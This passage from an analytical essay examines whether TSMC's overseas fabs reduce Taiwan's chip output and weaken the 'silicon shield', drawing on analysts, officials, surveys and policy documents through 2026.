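Taiwan's output could still grow in the 15 percent case. If world demand doubled and TSMC kept 90 percent of the market, Taiwan would make 153 high-end chips for every 90 it makes today, an increase of 70 percent. Its share of the market would fall to 76.5 percent.

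Doubling is a plausible assumption. An analyst on the July 2026 call recalled that TSMC had projected its 2 nm capacity would grow by about 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, and Wei replied that the figure was now higher.

TSMC's building plans also point to growth in Taiwan. The company has 19 advanced fabs and packaging plants there, according to the economics ministry's figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026), and it is building 13 more. Its Arizona plan totals 12 plants, most of which don't exist yet.

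### The case that Taiwan is losing its industry

Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president of research, wrote a critique of the American subsidies in 2024 with Chintay Shih, a former head of Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, and the economist Chang-Tai Hsieh. According to TrendForce's *TSMC's Former VP Burn Lin and Others Discuss How the US Chip* (2024), they expected the Arizona plant to struggle because Americans were skilled at designing chips but not at making them, and because TSMC's older plant near Portland still had costs 50 percent above Taiwan's after 25 years.

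They worried that inefficient plants might distract TSMC, so that it put less into innovation and into capacity in Taiwan, and a rival could then overtake it. Taiwan could lose its lead this way even if the American fabs never became significant.

So far there is little sign of this. TSMC says A14 is on schedule for 2028, and its gross margin reached 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The company expects its overseas fabs to lower that margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. It can easily afford this during an AI boom, but the loss would be harder to absorb in a slump.

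Liu Pei-chen, of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, worries that if TSMC's Arizona project succeeds, the industry's benefits will gradually move to America as suppliers follow the company there, Taiwan News reported. In January 2026 she expected six to eight Arizona fabs to make at least 150,000 wafers a month, close to American demand for AI chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *More TSMC investment in US would mean dual production hubs* (2026). TSMC would then have two production hubs and have to adjust how fully it ran its fabs in Taiwan.

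Her argument shows how a fall in Taiwan's share of production could become a fall in its output. While chips are scarce, TSMC can fill every fab it has. If demand dropped, cost would be a reason to cut production in Arizona, but American tariffs and customers who want chips made nearby would push TSMC to cut in Taiwan instead.

Lin Pei-hsiang, a senior official of the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), called the January deal "a substantial hollowing out of our country". The KMT and another opposition party, the Taiwan People's Party, have proposed a bill to limit transfers of chip technology. In a piece that Nenni reposted as *Notes from Central Taiwan*, Michael Turton, a columnist hostile to both parties, calls all this a distraction from the industry's real problems, which he thinks are at home. The industry had 34,000 unfilled jobs in 2025, and Taiwan's power company expects electricity demand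 to grow by more than 5 gigawatts by 2030, largely because of chips and AI.

Turton's point about labour also supports the critics' case, because engineers who go to Phoenix leave a workforce that is already short of people. Wei expects the Arizona expansion to create 18,000 jobs at TSMC, which has about 83,000 employees, 87 percent of them in Taiwan. Americans can fill many of those jobs, but starting up a fab takes experienced staff, and Patel and colleagues note that the supply of Taiwanese engineers for this work is limited.

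The critics' case is weaker on research. TSMC employs more than 8,000 researchers at its headquarters in Taiwan, while its American staff mostly support production, according to the envoy in Tokyo. The envoy also listed seven fabs for 1.4 nm chips, all in Taiwan. TSMC does plan a research centre in Arizona, and the critics would have a stronger case if the company began developing new nodes there.

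### Cost, clusters and know-how

Those who disagree with the critics argue mainly that chipmaking is hard to move. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, attributes the company's success to a "one-hour" ecosystem, in which a fab in Taiwan can get anything it needs from a supplier within an hour. Most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had not set up in Arizona by late 2025, and permits there took about twice as long as in Taiwan.

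Patel and colleagues report that TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but relies on an outside company, Linde, in Arizona. A failure at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's profit that quarter was US$1.4 million, down from US$140 million the quarter before.

Arizona has still done better than many people expected. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said that early yield, the proportion of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. The comparison was skewed in Arizona's favor, as Patel and colleagues point out. Engineers in Taiwan had already spent over two years refining the 4 nm process, and Arizona was making mostly small chips. A stray defect usually ruins one chip, so a wafer cut into small chips loses less of its area than one cut into large AI processors.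 But the fab was plainly working, which Lin and his co-authors had doubted.

The economist Pinelopi Goldberg offered an explanation in the Taipei Times in 2024. Her research with colleagues found that what chipmakers learn by doing belongs largely to the firm, rather than to the place where it makes chips, and carries over from one node to the next. A new TSMC fab can therefore draw on what the company learned in Taiwan, while a new competitor has to start with far less experience.

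This answers Lin, Shih and Hsieh's doubts about Arizona but is little comfort to Taiwan, because if the know-how belongs to TSMC rather than to the island, TSMC can take it elsewhere. Suppliers, staff and lower costs would keep production in Taiwan, but American policy is aimed at narrowing all three advantages. For now they are large, and the critics' fears look more reasonable for the 2030s than for the next few years.

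### Packaging and the supply of AI compute

In CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), its main advanced packaging process, TSMC mounts processor chips next to stacks of fast memory on a layer of fine wiring, then attaches the assembly to a base. The short connections let data reach the processor quickly. Without them, even a processor made on the newest node would spend much of its time waiting for data.

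Packaging is now a bottleneck. Wei said in July 2026 that capacity was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth". Testing machines were also scarce, and so were the power-management chips for data centres, which TSMC makes on very old nodes. More wafers from Arizona therefore won't necessarily provide more AI compute, because their chips also need memory, packaging and testing, and the finished processors need data centres with enough electricity.

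TSMC does its advanced packaging in Taiwan, where it planned four more packaging plants as of July 2025. Its first Arizona packaging plant was still in early construction in 2026, and TSMC has not said which products the plant will handle or when. Until it opens, Arizona wafers that need CoWoS packaging have to be shipped across the Pacific before their chips can become usable AI processors. Lee's forecast would therefore hold longer for finished AI processors than for wafers.

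Packaging could also leave Taiwan without TSMC moving it. Intel offers a competing method, EMIB-T. Wei said he would welcome its success, because customers who package their chips elsewhere can still buy more wafers from TSMC. His position makes sense for a company that earns most of its money from wafers, but Taiwan would lose the packaging work.

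## Would Taiwan be less safe if more chips were made elsewhere?

If more of the world's advanced chips come from Arizona and Kumamoto, Taiwan could become less safe even while its own industry grows. That would happen only if the need for Taiwan's chips affects decisions in Beijing or Washington. Lee has treated chips as one of several things that protect Taiwan. There is some evidence that they matter to American leaders, though less than Taiwan's location does. There is almost no direct evidence either way about Chinese leaders.

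### Two mechanisms behind one phrase

The idea of a silicon shield is older than TSMC's lead in manufacturing. The journalist Craig Addison set it out in a newspaper comment, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000). At the time, Taiwan was the third-largest maker of computer hardware, and firms such as IBM and Dell depended on it. Addison compared Taiwan to Kuwait, arguing that the United States had gone to war with Iraq in 1991 largely to protect the oil supply and would very probably act to protect its supply of computers too.

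Addison expected China's leaders to hold back because they would understand what an attack would do to the world's technology companies. He said little about China's own need for Taiwanese chips, a point others added later. McKinney (2024) writes in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* that by 2021 China also depended on these chips. Denny Roy of the East-West Center writes in Asia Times that Taiwan supplies about one-third of China's semiconductors.

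The phrase therefore covers two mechanisms. In the first, China holds back because war would cut off chips that its own economy needs. This assumes that China can neither replace the chips nor capture the fabs and run them, and that its leaders care more about losing the chips than about taking Taiwan. In the second, the United States and its allies defend Taiwan because they need the chips, and China holds back because it expects them to. This assumes that these countries have no other source and believe that fighting would save the supply rather than destroy it.

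TSMC's plants abroad mainly affect the second mechanism. A fab in Arizona gives American customers another source of chips, but Chinese customers couldn't count on it in a war. American export controls have done more to weaken the first mechanism, because China loses less when Taiwan's fabs stop if it already can't buy their best chips.

### What Lee said about deterrence and blockade

In his December 2023 interview with NOS, Lee said that the values of freedom and democracy, not just semiconductors, deter China from attacking. He thought an attack unlikely at the time because China had economic and social problems at home, and he urged democracies to work together to raise the penalties for an invasion. He had made a similar point to De Tijd that June, saying that the United States, Japan and European countries supported Taiwan for its chips, but also to defend democracy and contain authoritarian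 expansion. Both accounts of his remarks are Taiwan Today's paraphrases.

It isn't obvious how values would deter an army. Lee's remark makes most sense if he meant that democracies would punish an attack on another democracy because they share its values. His call for higher penalties supports this reading. The deterrent would then be the threat of sanctions or military force.

In April 2023, just after Chinese forces held three days of drills around Taiwan, Lee told Bloomberg that Beijing was "seriously looking at" a blockade. But he called a blockade "very costly and risky for any country, especially China", because it could escalate into a military confrontation with Taiwan and with China's other trading partners (Taipei Times, 2023). The ministry's summary, Taiwan Today's *Deputy Foreign Minister Lee gives Bloomberg exclusive interview* (2023), adds that he described Taiwan as a crucial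 chip supplier and said that tension in the strait would raise costs for everyone involved.

Lee also said Taiwan had spent two years building up stocks of critical goods and minerals, although its planning for a blockade was only at an "inception" stage. He acknowledged that foreign investors were worried and that some companies were thinking of moving operations out of the region, but said the data did not yet show any real impact.

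On another occasion as deputy minister, Lee told foreign journalists that Beijing would keep talking about a blockade because talk was the "cheapest way" to intimidate Taiwan. He saw little chance of a full blockade, since it would hurt the mainland too. Chung reports in *Beijing will keep up intimidation* that Lee said there were many "loopholes" for getting around a blockade but did not explain them.

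Lee's case against a blockade is thus mostly economic. It depends on China's trade with Taiwan and with the countries that do business there, and chips are only part of that trade.

In the published accounts, Lee does not connect any of this to TSMC's plants abroad. But one can infer that if chips provide only part of Taiwan's protection, making some of them elsewhere weakens its security less than the silicon shield argument implies. Plants abroad might even help with the penalties he wanted. A government with its own supply of chips can more easily impose sanctions on China, though it also has less to lose if Taiwan falls.

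### Do chips restrain China or tempt it?

According to Taipei Times (2022), Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued in 2022 that the company's role in the Chinese economy deterred China from attacking Taiwan. He had an interest in saying so, since customers were asking whether Taiwan was a safe place to buy from.

Roy doubts that chips would decide whether China attacks Taiwan, given China's past behaviour. In the early 1980s many observers expected Beijing to leave Hong Kong under British administration because the colony made money for China. Beijing took it back in 1997 anyway, and from 2020 it dismantled the city's civil liberties at some risk to its economy. It also accepted sanctions after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. Roy concludes that a Chinese leader would go to war if Taiwan seemed to be separating permanently from China and nothing else would stop it.

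These cases are reasonable evidence of what Beijing puts first, but weaker evidence about Taiwan, because China lost far less than it would in a major war and faced no foreign army. Roy himself thinks the shield discourages war for now.

In *The Chain of Peace*, political scientists Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that supply chains restrain China, but that TSMC is only one part of that restraint. They point out that if TSMC could make its chips using only Taiwanese inputs, China would have a good reason to invade and take the fabs. But the fabs need Dutch lithography machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals, all of which would stop arriving if China invaded. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely.

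Their academic study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence*, argues that trade in goods like these should deter conflict far more than ordinary trade, because a conqueror can't seize the inputs. That claim is about states in general, so it doesn't show how much weight Chinese leaders give to chips when they think about Taiwan. If it is right, though, TSMC's plants abroad make little difference to the first mechanism. China's progress in making its own machines matters much more, and Pham and Scholten believe that broad American export controls are speeding it up.

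Other analysts think the chip industry makes Taiwan a target. In 2022 a Chinese economist said that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, "we must seize TSMC". Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, quotes the remark but considers captured fabs "a hollow prize", because fighting could damage them, many engineers would refuse to stay, and foreign suppliers would cut the fabs off.

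That answer applies if China plans to capture the fabs, but China could also benefit from stopping them, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*. TSMC makes nearly all the most powerful AI processors in Taiwan. Export controls keep many of these from China, so a war that halted production would set back American AI more than Chinese AI. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive lead, they might see an attack as a way to both take Taiwan and close the gap in AI.

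By this argument, plants abroad eventually make Taiwan safer, because China gains less from stopping the fabs in Taiwan once others can replace them. But the years before that would be dangerous, because China would have a reason to act while American companies still had no alternative. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to become much less dependent on Taiwan for chips before 2030.

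They present all this as an extra incentive and expect politics to remain the main factor for Beijing. They also concede that outsiders don't know whether Xi Jinping thinks an AI breakthrough is close. Since they wrote, Washington has loosened the controls, easing licensing for Nvidia's H200 processor in January 2026 and later clearing sales to around ten Chinese companies, according to Pham and Scholten. China would have more to lose in a war if it could buy more of these chips.

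### Would the United States still help?

Critics of the overseas plants worry more about the second mechanism. Pham and Scholten argue that if the United States makes enough chips at home to get through a war over Taiwan, it will be less willing to defend the island. In August 2023, Vivek Ramaswamy, then a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, similarly suggested that America could abandon Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips.

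Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued the opposite in September 2025, asking how the United States could protect Taiwan if Taiwan made 95 percent of the chips. Roy finds this unconvincing because a Tomahawk missile takes two years to build and a destroyer takes five. Losing Taiwan's chips would delay new weapons, but American forces could still fight with the ones they had.

How much the plants weaken the American motive to defend Taiwan depends on how much of its own demand for chips the United States can meet. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects American production to lag behind demand and thinks it is unlikely to replace Taiwan's in the foreseeable future. Even with a large share of TSMC's newest capacity in Arizona, American companies would lose most of their supply in a war, so the motive would shrink but not disappear.

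The best evidence on official American thinking is the National Security Strategy of December 2025. In the passage DefenseScoop quotes, the Trump administration said Taiwan receives attention "partly" because of its dominance in chips but "mostly" because of its location, which gives access to the western Pacific and separates Northeast from Southeast Asia. This supports Lee's view that partners care about more than chips, but the other reason the administration gave was geography, not democracy. Two months later the administration did not mention Taiwan in its National Defense Strategy, as Taipei Times (2026) noted, so neither document is a reliable guide to what a president would do in a crisis.

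The Taipei Times commentary *There is no such thing as a “silicon shield”* (2025) argues that the United States would help Taiwan because of its location, even if the island had the economy of Guam, and points out that the United States was on Taiwan's side when it was a dictatorship. Neither the values Lee emphasizes nor the silicon shield easily explains that earlier support. But Brookings' *Thinking through America's baseline priorities on Taiwan* describes how American motives have shifted over the decades between location, symbolism, the economy and democracy, and considers all four still relevant.

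Polling offers slight evidence that Taiwan's chips make Americans more willing to defend it. In a Reagan Institute survey of June 2025, 70 percent of Americans supported military action if China invaded or blockaded Taiwan. Taiwan News reports that support rose to as much as 78 percent when the pollsters gave people reasons to defend Taiwan. Taipei Times (2025) lists chip production among the top reasons, at 71 percent. If that figure is the level of support among people who had heard the chip argument, the argument added only one point. Respondents were also answering in peacetime, without actual casualties to weigh.

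Defense Priorities rejects the second mechanism because a war with China would harm the United States far more than losing the chips would. It wants Washington to ease tensions and use the time to find other suppliers. This concern was still current in November 2026, when Goldstein (2026) published *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*.

Others expect the plants to tie the United States more closely to Taiwan. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that cooperation on chips and AI could strengthen the shield by giving the United States a larger stake in Taiwan's security. Pham and Scholten worry about American self-sufficiency, but they accept a TSMC fab in Arizona as a sensible hedge. They object to rebuilding the entire supply chain in the United States.

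But America could depend on TSMC without depending on Taiwan. An Arizona fab keeps America dependent on the island only while the fab relies on packaging and research done there, and that dependence will weaken as TSMC's planned American sites take over the work. In *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, the political scientist Roger Chifeng Liu accepts that either outcome is possible. He writes that plants abroad may secure American support, but he also reports the fear in Taiwan that moving too much advanced research and production would erode the island's strategic value.

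### Staying "indispensable"

The Taiwanese government has tried to guard against that loss by keeping the newest technology at home, the policy Deputy Foreign Minister François Wu defended in a December 2025 interview. He also said the best way to reduce the risk to chip supplies was to "prevent the war" rather than move fabs abroad, according to the Taipei Times. In July 2026, after TSMC's latest American pledge, the Cabinet again promised to keep the newest technology in Taiwan, Focus Taiwan reported.

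Wu appeals to interests more openly than Lee did. In a June 2026 interview, reported by Davies in *If China attacks Taiwan, you will be affected too*, he asked, "Why would France protect the Taiwanese?" and answered that France has important interests in the region. He doesn't rely on chips alone either, and has named peace and free navigation in the strait as shared interests. At a trade show in September 2026 he spoke, much as Lee had, of the democratic values that Taiwan and France share.

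The two positions are compatible, since Lee never said that chips don't matter. A government unsure what would persuade Washington to act has good reason to preserve every possible motive. But the positions are somewhat at odds in practice, because the more Taiwan insists that the world can't do without its chips, the more reason other countries have to build their own fabs. The Taipei Times commentary also warns that talk of a shield makes Taiwan seem to be holding the world hostage. Wu seemed to have this impression in mind at the trade show when he said that Taiwan used technology "to connect with the world, not to control it", as AsiaOne reported.

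Lee had trouble getting his message across. In the programme that featured him, NOS told viewers that Taiwan saw the chip industry as "life insurance" against an invasion, according to Reuters.

People in Taiwan are sharply divided over whether TSMC's American investment makes them safer. Wen-Chin Wu, a political economist at Academia Sinica, found in surveys that some think it strengthens deterrence and ties with Washington, while others fear it weakens the silicon shield. More than half expected the United States to use force to defend them, but that share fell by about ten percentage points after Donald Trump's election, according to APARC's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*.

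These surveys measure what people in Taiwan believe, not what Beijing or Washington intends, but those beliefs can also affect Taiwan's safety. Wen-Chin Wu argues that people's willingness to fight depends partly on how much support they expect. Roy recounts that former president Ma Ying-jeou has called TSMC's investment a "protection fee". If many Taiwanese come to agree with Ma and doubt that they will get any protection in return, they could become less willing to fight, and the plants could weaken Taiwan's defence even if American plans stay the same.
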